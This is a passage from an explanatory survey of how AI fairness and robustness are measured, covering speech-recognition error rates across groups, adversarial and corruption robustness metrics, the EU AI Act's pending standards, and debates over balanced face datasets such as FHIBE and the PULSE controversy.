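A speech therapist would probably need a transcript that includes a speaker's repetitions, while someone dictating an email might not want them. Lin and colleagues warn that testing against transcripts without disfluencies can fail to reflect how people who stutter want their speech represented. The best solution is to ask them, and their answers may vary by person and use.

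Reference transcripts contain mistakes too. Meta checked 200 of the transcripts in Fair-Speech and found a WER of 1.47%. Mistakes at that rate hardly matter when a system's WER is 20%, but they could account for a substantial part of Qwen3's 2.8% WER for white speakers. If so, the true ratio between the WERs for Black and white speakers could differ noticeably from the reported one.

WER doesn't measure how errors affect people, either. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) found that speech recognition errors made African American participants feel "othered". The same number of errors may affect someone differently if others have often treated their speech as improper.

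### Metrics based on meaning

Researchers have proposed metrics that give more weight to errors that change the meaning, but few papers use them. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Cheng, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) surveyed 305 speech recognition papers from a leading conference between 2023 and 2025. Word error rate (WER) appeared in 86.6% of them, and 180 used no other metric.

The survey examined two metrics that take meaning into account. The Embedding Error Rate (EmbER) gives less weight to a wrong word if it is close in meaning to the right one. Semantic Distance (SemDist) compares the meanings of whole sentences. EmbER was a tenth as high when a system wrote "this store" for "the store" as when it wrote "plastic snack" for "plastic snake", and SemDist was also much lower for the first mistake. WER was the same for both. But EmbER counted the harmless extra word in "go to meet" (for "go meet")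 about as heavily as the "snack" mistake, so it does not always reflect how much an error changes the meaning.

Cheng and colleagues then ran four speech systems on five datasets with about 185,000 recordings in total. They used a regression to test how well each metric could be predicted from the speaker (age, sex, first language and any speech disorder), the recording (length and noise level), the dataset and the system. The regression explained 4% of the variation in WER and 29% in EmbER. They conclude that EmbER and SemDist reveal biases that WER hides.

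The result shows that WER can miss patterns, but a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean a larger disparity between groups. The regression includes noise, the dataset and the system, so some of the 29% may have little to do with who is speaking. Two other metrics that ignore meaning, the match error rate and word information lost, also responded more strongly to speakers' characteristics than WER did. Their values can't exceed 100%, so a transcript full of invented words affects them less than it affects WER, which may explain part of the difference.

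Speakers with speech disorders had high error rates on all four systems, but, perhaps unexpectedly, women and people speaking English as a second language were easier to transcribe than others. In Fair-Speech, one of the five datasets, second-language speakers were also easier to transcribe. Ginjala and colleagues explain that a disproportionate share of the dataset's native English speakers are Black or Native American, groups for which many systems make more errors. A tester who looked only at first language could wrongly conclude that a foreign accent makes speech easier to transcribe.

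### Recognizing a speaker's voice

Some banks let customers confirm their identity by speaking. The system compares the customer's voice with an earlier recording, much as a face matcher compares photographs. Testers therefore measure the same two error rates for each group, and some combine them into a single score such as GARBE.

This task, speaker verification, is easy to confuse with speaker identification, in which a system picks the most likely speaker from a list. *Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics* tested identification with a 2021 version of Microsoft's service, which could handle at most 24 speakers. The service chose the right person 77.6% of the time for white speakers, 69.7% for Latino speakers, 65.8% for Black speakers and 61.2% for Asian speakers. These figures do not show how often a bank would lock out its customers or admit an impostor, because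 the test had no threshold and every speaker was on the list. With so few speakers, a handful of unusually difficult voices could also have affected the results.

Like a face matcher, a speaker verification system can tell people apart equally well in two groups and still treat the groups differently. Lin and colleagues cite research in which the scores became badly calibrated for accents that were rare in the training data, even though the system could still tell the speakers apart. A score might mean that a match is 100 times as likely as a mismatch for most speakers, but only ten times as likely for speakers with a rare accent. A bank that accepted both groups at that score would risk more fraud on the second group's accounts.

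Voices also change with age and illness, so a system that works when a customer signs up may reject the same person years later. A test that records everyone on a single day would miss this and might underestimate the false non-match rate for people whose voices change quickly. Results vary widely between individuals too, so a group's average may be a poor estimate of a particular customer's chance of being locked out.

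### Voice tasks with contested aims

The main objection to some uses of speech technology is to what the system tries to predict. Several companies and research groups have built software that scores job candidates partly on their pauses and intonation. Lin and colleagues note that such systems have advised candidates to "speak more fluently", although employers already tend to penalize people with speech disorders.

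Suppose a hiring system learns from interviewers' ratings and reproduces them perfectly for every group. It would satisfy equalized odds, because that criterion measures errors against those ratings. But if the interviewers marked down good programmers for stuttering, the system would too. To test it properly, the employer would need a better measure of ability to do the job, such as later job performance, though that would cover only the candidates it hired. Fluency may be a reasonable requirement for a radio presenter, so whether it is unfair to mark people down for stuttering depends partly on the job.

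A system that infers gender from voices and classifies every speaker as "female" or "male" has no correct label for many non-binary people, and may misgender transgender people whose voices don't fit the patterns it learned for their gender. Lin and colleagues argue that greater accuracy would not remove the harm, because many people never agreed to have a machine assign them a gender. Auditors who need gender labels to check whether a speech system works equally well for women and men can ask participants for them, as Meta did for Fair-Speech. The dataset's terms allow researchers to compare error rates between groups but forbid them to build models that predict participants' demographic labels.

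## Defining and measuring robustness

Robustness broadly means that a system keeps performing well when its inputs change, but researchers use the word for several different kinds of change.

In *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) examined 53 studies of how image systems cope with natural disturbances such as blur and rain, and found that formal mathematical definitions of robustness were "largely absent". In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) analysed 560 papers from across AI and called robustness "ill-defined". The general definition they offer is that a model's performance should not suffer from errors in its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. This definition doesn't mention inputs, although the two main branches of research they describe both concern altered inputs.

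Most robustness tests address one of four questions:

| Question | Usual metric |
|---|---|
| Can anyone find a small change that causes an error? | Robust accuracy |
| How many errors do common disturbances cause on average? | Mean corruption error, or word error rate (WER) in noise |
| How well does the system do on data collected elsewhere? | Effective robustness |
| Does the system keep working as conditions change? | Repeated tests against a fixed threshold |

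### Worst-case changes

Suppose a model *f* gives an image *x* its correct label, *y*. In the adversarial sense, the model is robust on that image if

*f*(*x*′) = *y* for every altered image *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε

where ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ is the size of the alteration and ε is the largest size allowed. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that meet this condition.

The result of a robustness test depends on how the tester measures the size of a change to an image. Tocchetti and colleagues describe three common measures: the number of pixel values that change (L₀), the ordinary geometric distance between the images (L₂) and the largest change to any single value (L∞). Changing 100 pixel values by 3 each gives an L₂ distance of 30, and so does changing one value by 30. A test that limits the change to each value to 8 allows only the first alteration, while a test that limits the number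 of changed values to ten allows only the second.

Testers can't try every possible alteration, so they run an attack, which is software that searches for a harmful one. A weak attack may miss alterations that a better one would find, so the accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy. *Certified robustness* gives a lower limit, because it counts only images with a proof that no allowed alteration changes the label. If a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly, an attack changes the label on 40 of those, and proofs cover 30 of the remaining 50, its robust accuracy is between 30% and 50%.

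Around 2014, researchers found that invisible changes to an image could turn a model's confident correct answer into a confident wrong one. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers for the altered images. In a 2017 experiment, Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a model this way on small photographs of animals and vehicles. It classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under an attack that refined each alteration in seven steps, and to 45.8% under one that took twenty.

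A limit on the size of changes to an input suits an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, but it fits natural disturbances badly. Drenkow and colleagues cite salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. This noise exceeds the usual size limits, although a person can still see what the picture shows.

### Common corruptions

For natural disturbances, researchers usually measure average performance instead of the worst case. The best-known image test is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. Its *mean corruption error* (mCE) compares a model with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

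1. For each corruption, add up the model's error rates at the five severities.
2. Divide by the same total for AlexNet.
3. Average the results over all the corruptions.

Drenkow and colleagues write the formula as a plain sum, but the scores they quote are averages. AlexNet scores 100%, and lower is better. A variant called relative corruption error first subtracts each model's errors on clean images, so it measures only the errors the corruption adds.

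The scores in the review are old, but they show what the metric can detect. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, had an mCE of 76.7%, meaning it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. Researchers reduced this to 69.3% by adding training pictures with painted-over textures, which made the model rely more on shapes. Of the 31 studies that tested several kinds of corruption, 20 found that noise did the most damage. In 11 studies, noise cut accuracy by more than 20%, even with a technique meant to prevent this.

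### Data from somewhere else

A system may also meet uncorrupted data that differ from its training data. Drenkow and colleagues use probability to distinguish this *distribution shift* from corruption. A snow-covered street sign in Florida is a rare event within the conditions the developer assumed, so it counts as a corruption. Moving the system to a country with different signs changes those conditions, so it counts as a shift. The distinction depends on the developer's assumptions, so the same snowy picture is a shift if the developer assumed that it never snows.

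Models that do well on familiar data usually do better on new data too, so high accuracy on new data may only reflect a good model overall. *Effective robustness* corrects for this:

effective robustness = accuracy on new data − β(accuracy on original data)

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on new data minus the accuracy expected from its score on the original test. The expected accuracy comes from β, the trend across many other models. If models that score 80% on the original test typically score 68% on the new one, a model that scores 80% on the original and 73% on the new one has an effective robustness of five percentage points.

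Rohan Taori and colleagues, who proposed the effective robustness metric in 2020, tested 204 image models and found that robustness to artificial corruptions often did not carry over to natural differences between photographs. A year later, OpenAI's CLIP matched an older model's accuracy of 76.2% on the standard ImageNet test but recognized 60.2% of objects in sketches, compared with 25.2% for the older model, a very large gain in effective robustness. However, CLIP had learned from 400 million internet images, which probably included many sketches, so the sketches may have been familiar to it even though they differed from the standard ImageNet photographs.

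### Conditions that change over time

A system can pass every test before release and get worse later, as cameras age or different people start using it. A draft standard for neural networks from ISO (2025) would require organizations to keep collecting data from actual use and to check them against the thresholds from the original tests, more often where the risk is higher. If *P*(*t*) is the performance measured at time *t* and *T* is the threshold, the condition is

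*P*(*t*) ≥ *T* at every check

In the draft's example linking robustness to fairness, a developer tests a speech system on equal numbers of women and men, but 80% of its users are men. Ginjala and colleagues measured a word error rate (WER) of 3.1% for women and 6.8% for men when they tested Qwen3-ASR-1.7B on the Fair-Speech recordings. At those rates, the overall WER is about 5.0% if each sex speaks half the words, and about 6.1% if men speak 80% of them. If the limit were 5.5%, the system would pass before release and fail in use, even though its error rate had not risen for either sex. If the error rates for women and men were equal, the larger share of men would not change the overall WER.

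The draft also defines *stability* as the ability to produce the same output under specified changes to the input. Stability differs from maintaining performance, because an airport gate that rejects everyone is stable but wrongly rejects every passenger it should admit.

### Higher accuracy or a smaller loss

Suppose a buyer tests two models on clean images and then on corrupted ones:

| | Model X | Model Y | More robust |
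|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 95% | 80% | |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 75% | 70% | X |
| Accuracy lost (percentage points) | 20 | 10 | Y |
| Share of accuracy kept | 79% | 88% | Y |
| Increase in errors | 5 times | 1.5 times | Y |

All of these measures are in use. Mean corruption error favours X because it depends on the errors that remain. Relative corruption error, which depends on the errors added, favours Y, as does the *robustness score*, which divides accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones.

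Either model could have the higher effective robustness. X scores five points more than Y on corrupted images, so its effective robustness is higher only if the trend across other models rises by less than five points as clean accuracy goes from 80% to 95%. Adding models to the comparison could change that trend and reverse the ranking of X and Y.

For most buyers, X is the better choice. It is more accurate on both clean and corrupted images, so it makes fewer errors whatever share of the images is corrupted. Y's smaller loss of accuracy matters in two situations. The first is when an operator has planned for the error rate on clean images. Corrupted images would then produce five times as many mistakes as expected from X, but only one and a half times as many from Y. The second is when real conditions are worse than the test, as they may be. If a harsher corruption lowered each model's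 accuracy by the same number of points again, X would fall to 55% and Y to 60%.

The same conflict arises in current speech systems. Ginjala and colleagues also ran their nine systems with added noise, echo, inserted silence and *masking*, which blanks out short pieces of the recording. These are some of the WERs on Fair-Speech:

| System | Clean | Strong echo | 30% masked | Masked WER / clean WER |
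|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 4.7% | 5.0% | 33.9% | 7.2 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 7.8% | 8.4% | 36.8% | 4.7 |
| Wav2Vec2-large | 32.1% | 35.0% | 58.9% | 1.8 |

"Noise-normalized WER" has no single agreed formula, but one simple way to calculate it is to divide the WER in difficult conditions by the clean WER. By this measure, Wav2Vec2 is by far the most robust of the three systems under masking. It also adds the fewest errors, about 27 per 100 words, compared with 29 for the others. But it still gets more than half the words wrong, and Qwen3 would be a better choice for anyone who needs a transcript.

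The system that is more accurate on clean audio is sometimes less accurate on degraded audio. On the Common Voice recordings, all three versions of Whisper made fewer errors than Wav2Vec2 when the sound was clean. With 30% of the sound masked, one version of Whisper had a WER of 63.0%, compared with 57.6% for Wav2Vec2. This is likely because Whisper's language model can get stuck repeating itself when it has too little sound to work from. On Fair-Speech, masking made the smallest version of Whisper insert 51,797 extra words, 86% of them in repeated phrases, while Qwen3 inserted 1,353.

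### Choosing and weighting the disturbances

A single robustness score also depends on which disturbances go into it and how much each one counts. In this invented example, two models face noise and fog:

| | Errors in noise | Errors in fog | Plain average | Average relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 90% | 45% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Model P | 45% | 30% | 37.5% | 58% |
| Model Q | 60% | 18% | 39.0% | 53% |

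P has the lower unweighted average error, but Q has the better mCE because mCE measures errors relative to a baseline. The baseline, a classifier from 2012, makes twice as many errors in noise as in fog, so dividing by its error rates makes each error in noise count half as much as one in fog. Which new models look robust therefore depends partly on the baseline's weaknesses.

Neither average reflects a particular buyer's conditions. If 90% of the difficult images from a security camera are noisy and 10% are foggy, P gets 43.5% of them wrong and Q gets 55.8% wrong. On a foggy coast with the opposite mix, P gets 31.5% wrong and Q gets 22.2% wrong. Drenkow and colleagues criticize the standard metrics for giving every corruption the same weight, although some are much more common or have much worse consequences than others. The way a benchmark divides up its corruptions also affects the average.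 If it lists three kinds of noise and one kind of fog, noise counts three times as much as fog.

Most of the techniques in the review had faced only a narrow range of tests. Researchers had evaluated 25 specifically on sensor faults, such as noise, but only nine on changes in the surroundings, such as lighting and rain. In 18 studies the training data included corruptions, and in ten of these the corruptions appeared to match those in the test. Such a match can make a model look more robust than it is, because other experiments found that training on one corruption preserves accuracy on that corruption but not on unfamiliar ones.

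Improving one kind of robustness can reduce another. One group of researchers gave an image model an extra layer that imitates early visual processing in primates. When they removed the layer's random element, or its filters for fine detail, the model handled common corruptions better but adversarial attacks worse.

### The AI Act and its missing standards

As adopted in 2024, Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to ensure that high-risk systems have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives, and are as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The article classes adversarial inputs under cybersecurity rather than robustness, so the legal meaning of robustness is narrower than the one researchers use.

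Tamponi and colleagues argue that nobody can test a robustness requirement until someone specifies the "robustness of what" and the "robustness to what". The first depends on which errors matter. A video filter for children should keep showing only harmless videos in bad conditions, even if it blocks some good ones, while a shop may accept false alarms from a camera system as long as the system keeps catching thieves. The second depends on the setting. Protection against deliberate attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to a scientist forecasting the spread of a virus.

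Tamponi and colleagues find the existing standards too abstract. The only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted by late 2025 gives an overview of methods, covers only neural networks, and describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No test could confirm that, because no test covers every circumstance. They propose general standards for shared terms and principles, more specific standards for each field, and a collection of tests to which companies could contribute. The collection would be updated regularly because a detailed standard could be out of date soon after publication.

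ISO's draft keeps the phrase "under any circumstances" but would require an organization to describe the disturbances it expects and their possible strength, and to set and justify thresholds. The organization would also have to test the disturbances separately where possible, and in realistic combinations. These requirements are an improvement, but the organization still chooses the disturbances and the thresholds. If the maker of Model X promised at least 75% accuracy on corrupted images, and the maker of Model Y promised a loss of no more than ten points, each model would pass its own maker's test and fail the other's.

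The details matter legally because the law presumes that a system complies with a requirement if it meets the corresponding harmonised standard, which is a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. These will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as policing and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. By October 2026, the only harmonised standard available covered quality management.

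The standard for robustness is at an early stage. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, shows that work on a combined standard for accuracy and robustness began in May 2025. In July 2026, the list of major projects in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) included parts of the same framework on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on robustness. DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start of a separate part on robustness, 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply. The work is also hard for outsiders to follow. In November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the European Commission to make the process more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

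### Fairness under perturbation

A disturbance can affect some groups more than others, so a system that is fair in a quiet room may be unfair in a noisy one. Lin and colleagues define fairness under perturbation in two ways. Applied to the WERs of groups A and B, their conditions are:

|A's WER in noise − B's WER in noise| ≤ ε

|increase in A's WER − increase in B's WER| ≤ ε′

The tester sets the tolerances, ε and ε′, and averages the results over a realistic range of disturbances. The first condition limits the gap between the groups in noise, and the second limits how much more the noise hurts one group than the other.

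Suppose noise has this effect:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER in quiet | 5% | 10% | 5 | 2.0 |
| WER in noise | 15% | 22% | 7 | 1.5 |
| Increase (points) | 10 | 12 | 2 | |

With a tolerance of five points, the system fails the first condition, because the gap in noise is seven points, but passes the second, because the increases differ by only two. The second condition ignores the gap that already existed without noise. The system could also pass the first condition and fail the second. If noise raised group A's WER to 17% and group B's to 16%, the gap in noise would be only one point, but group A's WER would have risen by 12 points and group B's by six.

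As with the speech systems compared earlier, the gap and the ratio give conflicting results. A tester who reported only the ratio could conclude that noise makes the system fairer, although group B now has seven more errors per 100 words than group A, up from five.

### Covered faces

This happened in a test of face recognition. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2024), in *Fairness Under Cover*, digitally added objects such as sunglasses and masks to photographs from Racial Faces in the Wild. They tested four models, and these are the error rates for one that had learned from equal numbers of people in each group:

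| Share of pairs judged wrongly | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 7.5% | 7.3% | 4.8% | 6.4% | 2.7 | 1.56 |
| One object | 24.1% | 21.4% | 18.7% | 21.1% | 5.4 | 1.29 |
| One or two objects | 27.7% | 24.6% | 23.6% | 25.3% | 4.1 | 1.17 |

A single object doubled the gap between the best- and worst-served groups but lowered the ratio between them. The summary scores for face matching also disagreed. With one object, the Inequity Rate improved from 3.0 to 1.9 and GARBE from 0.29 to 0.17, while the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, which uses differences, got slightly worse. Mamede and colleagues explain that the disparities grew, but the overall error rates grew faster, so any score that divides the disparity by the overall error rate improves.

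Accuracy fell most for African faces in all four models, whichever objects the researchers added. To find out why, Mamede and colleagues estimated which pixels had most influenced each wrong rejection. With one object added, 48% of those pixels lay on the object for African faces, compared with 37% for Asian faces. This suggests that the sunglasses or mask influenced the model more when the face was African, though it doesn't explain what caused the difference. The photographs in this collection are deliberately hard to tell apart, so the error rates are higher than most users would experience.

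### Noise, silence and accents

In speech recognition, how a disturbance affects measured disparities between groups depends on the type of disturbance. When Ginjala and colleagues masked 30% of the sound in Fair-Speech, the ratio of the worst-served ethnic group's word error rate (WER) to the best-served group's fell for all nine systems, because every group's WER became high. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the most equal results across accents when the sound was clean. With background noise at a tenth of the power of the speech, its WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian ones, and both the gap and the ratio increased.

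Inserted silence caused the most erratic results. Adding silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length made the smallest Whisper model's word error rate (WER) about four times as high for African accents but barely changed it for Canadian accents. The ratio of the highest accent group's WER to the lowest rose from 3.2 to 15, then fell back to about 3.5 when the silence equaled half or three quarters of the recording's length. In the largest Whisper model, the three-quarters setting reduced the WER for Indian accents from 19.2% to 14.5% but raised it for English accents from 7.7% to 30.4%. A tester who tried only one amount of silence could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about which speakers are most at risk. Some of these swings may be due to chance, because some groups had as few as 50 recordings, and a few transcripts that repeat the same words over and over can greatly raise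 a small group's WER.

Lin and colleagues cite research showing that telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's, so the harm can begin before the sound reaches the AI system.

### Unequal protection from attacks

Fairness under perturbation also has a worst-case definition, by Lin and colleagues. It builds on work by Vedant Nanda and others, who in 2021 compared how well models resist adversarial attacks for different demographic groups. A model can be equally accurate for two groups on unaltered inputs and still be much more vulnerable to attack for one of them.

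Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attacks, can create such differences. In 2021, Han Xu and colleagues used it to train a model on equal numbers of pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Under attack, the model recognized 67% of the cars but only 17% of the cats. They found that ordinary training on the same pictures did not produce such large differences in accuracy on unaltered images. This is only indirect evidence about demographic fairness, because the pictures were not of people, but it shows that training on equal numbers of pictures from each class doesn't guarantee equal protection. A group whose members a face matcher already confuses more often could likewise end up with less protection.

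### Who meets the disturbance

The two conditions proposed by Lin and colleagues apply the same disturbances to every group, which isolates the system's own contribution to a disparity. In daily life, some groups may face more noise than others, for example because they work in factories or have cheaper phones. Suppose that, in the earlier example, 10% of group A's speech and 50% of group B's takes place in noise. Group A's overall WER is then 6% and group B's is 16%, a gap of ten points, which is wider than in either the quiet test or the noisy one. To measure this gap, a tester has to know where people use the system, as well as how the system responds to noise.

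## What a better dataset can and cannot settle

Fairness tests depend on *dataset curation*, which means choosing, balancing, labelling and documenting the data used to train or test a system. Some researchers think most unfairness in AI starts with poor data and that developers should therefore fix the data first. Others think this view places too little responsibility on the people who design the systems.

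### The case for starting with the data

A tester can't measure errors for people who are missing from the test. *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2018) estimated that Labeled Faces in the Wild, then a standard test of face matching, was 69.9% white and 2.9% Indian. Some developers don't check for bias at all, which Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) attributes partly to a lack of photographs whose subjects had consented to this use.

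Too little training data can also cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested commercial face matchers on equal numbers of difficult pairs of face photographs from each of four racial groups. Microsoft's matcher judged 87.6% of Caucasian pairs correctly but only 79.7% of Asian pairs. The matcher from Baidu, a Chinese company, judged 89.1% of Caucasian pairs and 90.3% of Asian pairs correctly. The companies' training data are not public, but Baidu probably had more photographs of Asian people.

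Bad labels can create a disparity where none exists. Suppose a face matcher wrongly rejects 2% of same-person pairs in both group A and group B, but 3% of group B's "same-person" pairs actually show two different people. The system correctly rejects nearly all of those mislabeled pairs, and the test counts each rejection as an error. Group B's measured false non-match rate (FNMR) is then about 4.9%, more than twice group A's. *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* (Wu and Bowyer, 2023) reports this kind of error in VGGFace2, where photographs of different people were filed under one name. Other researchers had used VGGFace2 to build "balanced" tests.

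Alice Xiang, who leads AI governance at Sony, argues in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that a developer can sometimes reduce a disparity late in a project, but that no later adjustment can make up for collecting people's photographs without consent or payment.

### FHIBE

Xiang's team released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in November 2025 to show that a better source of test data was possible. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from more than 80 countries and territories, compared with seven countries for the second Casual Conversations dataset. Testers can use the photographs to check systems that detect people, match faces, estimate poses or answer questions about images.

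Participants reported their age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone and hairstyle, as well as the lighting and weather in each photograph. Annotators outlined faces and bodies. Xiang says the team asked for pronouns instead of gender identity because people more often share their pronouns publicly.

Every participant signed a consent form and received at least the local minimum wage. The invitations included a warning that strangers might misuse the photographs, for example to make deepfakes. Participants can withdraw at any time, and Sony then removes their images and tells everyone who downloaded the dataset to delete the old version. Withdrawal can't undo research already published.

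Collecting the photographs cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal advice and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total is roughly $74 per photograph, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Copying photographs from the internet costs far less.

*FHIBE*, a post by the team, reports that existing models tended to work better for younger and lighter-skinned people, although results varied by model and task. OpenAI's CLIP misgendered people based on their hairstyle and presentation. BLIP-2, which answers questions about images, disproportionately linked people of African ancestry with rural settings and crime. A face-matching error rate would not have revealed those associations.

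The dataset's protections also limit what it can measure. The team left out children for privacy reasons, although NIST had found more false matches among the youngest people. It also excluded residents of mainland China and four US states, and required participants to pass a short English test. Older people are under-represented. The team aimed for equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but even an equal split of 1,981 people would put only about 40 in each group. If a system made no errors on 40 people, its true error rate could still be as high as 7.5%.

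FHIBE's terms forbid using it to train AI systems, except for work on detecting or reducing bias. They also forbid using it to evaluate law enforcement tools and some high-risk immigration systems. This protects participants from contributing to uses they may oppose, but it means nobody can use the dataset to check a police face search for bias.

### The PULSE dispute

In June 2020, PULSE, a program by researchers at Duke University, turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a sharp image of a white man, which started an argument about how much bias comes from data. PULSE searched the possible outputs of an image generator for a realistic face that would match the blurred photograph when shrunk. Many different faces can match the same blurred image.

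Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". The generator had been trained mainly on photographs of white people, and LeCun said the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias."

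According to The Gradient's account of the exchange, LeCun answered that he had never called data the only cause, and listed four others: the features a system uses, its architecture, its training objective, and how people deploy it. He maintained that data were the main cause in modern systems, because neural networks learn their own features instead of relying on ones that people design.

The researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi objected that the choice of error measure could matter even with complete data. A system trained on the whole American population could make almost everyone look white if it minimized one measure of error, and produce more Black faces if it minimized another.

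A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose that 60 of 100 blurred photographs show light-skinned people and 40 show dark-skinned people, and that nothing in the blur distinguishes them. One system always chooses the more common skin tone, and the other chooses at random in the proportions it learned:

| | Light-skinned people shown correctly | Dark-skinned people shown correctly | Total correct |
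|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60 |
| At random, in proportion | 36 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 52 |

Both systems learned the proportions perfectly from the same data. The first is more accurate overall but wrong about every dark-skinned person.

PULSE's developers also blamed unbalanced training data. They retrained the system on more varied photographs, and *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that the retrained system was between 79% and 90% accurate on race. The artist Mario Klingemann obtained more varied faces from a similar generator and blamed PULSE's search method. Changing either the data or the method could therefore change the result.

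Part of the dispute was about responsibility. The computer scientist Charles Isbell complained that blaming the data relieved designers of the duty to examine their own assumptions. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper, separates the question of where bias arises from that of who is responsible for it. Even if all of PULSE's bias had come from the photographs, its designers would still have chosen a generator trained on them.

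### Hooker's argument about model design

Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, argues that a model can add to the harm instead of merely reflecting its data. The design choices Hooker discusses include training length and differential privacy. Stopping training early can leave a model less accurate on rare examples. Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn about any one person, usually by adding random noise. A rare group has fewer examples to outweigh the noise, so the model's accuracy on that group can fall further.

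Both examples depend on some people being rare in the data, so they are evidence that data and design interact, not that data are unimportant. Hooker's case for changing the design is partly practical. As *Bias in the Machine* summarizes it, a developer who wants to fix the data must know in advance which characteristics are linked to harm and have reliable labels for all of them. Developers rarely have that knowledge or those labels. Changing the training method can sometimes help without the labels.

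In speech technology, Lin and colleagues warn against treating bias as "merely" a dataset imbalance. They distinguish existing social prejudices, such as the belief that some dialects are improper, from the effects of engineering choices and from problems that appear only in use. More recordings could help a system that learned from people reading aloud and struggles with ordinary conversation, but they would not stop telephone compression from degrading women's voices more than men's.

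### Training on equal numbers

LeCun had suggested equalizing how often each category appears in training. Wang and colleagues had already tried this with faces. They trained the same kind of network twice, once on CASIA-WebFace, which is about 85% Caucasian, and once on a new set with about 3,500 people from each of four groups. The test used 6,000 difficult pairs from each group:

| Pairs judged correctly | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
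|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CASIA-WebFace | 92.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% | 84.9% |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.9% | 93.0% | 90.6% | 91.0% |

The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 8.2 points to 3.3. Balancing the data may not explain all of the improvement, because the new set also had about 40% more people and 18% more photographs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may exist because darker faces are harder to process, especially in poor light, but they did not test this.

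Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, kept the amount of data fixed. They trained networks on 89 different mixes of the four groups, always with 5,000 people and 18 photographs of each. They measured bias by the variance of the four groups' accuracies, which is zero if all four are equal. These are four of the mixes:

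| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% from each group | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 13.5 |
| 30% African, the rest equal | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 8.2 |
| 60% African, the rest equal | 76.0% | 72.1% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 9.5 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 0.6 |

The last mix had the lowest variance of all 89, so choosing the training data by variance alone would have selected it, even though every group did worse than with the balanced mix. The mix with 60% African faces is a better choice because it raised accuracy on African faces by more than four points without lowering it for any other group.

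Small differences between these mixes may be due to chance. The paper gives one result for each mix, and the variance changed erratically between similar ones. In one series that began with 30% Indian faces, each later mix replaced about 80 more Indian people with African people, and the variance went from 10.5 to 13.3, 10.4, 12.2 and then 8.2. The networks were also much less accurate than those of Wang and colleagues on the same test, so the best mix for them may not be best for a more accurate system.

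Gwilliam and colleagues repeated another experiment five times, which makes its results more reliable. A network trained only on Caucasian faces judged 76.4% of Asian pairs correctly, while one trained on the same number of Asian people judged 71.8% correctly. One possible reason is that faces filled more of the frame in the Asian training photographs than in the test photographs, so including equal numbers of people may not make the photographs equally useful.

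Adding photographs of people already in a dataset can also improve accuracy more than adding new people. Gwilliam and colleagues started with 2,500 people from each group and ten photographs of each person, then added 12,500 photographs to one group. In all but one comparison, accuracy improved more when the added photographs showed people already in the dataset than when they showed 1,250 new people.

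Kotwal and Marcel conclude from their review that unbalanced training data contribute to disparities but do not fully explain them. They also point out that balancing a dataset by discarding photographs of the larger groups to match the smallest one leaves the system with less training data and may make it less accurate overall.

### Changing the network

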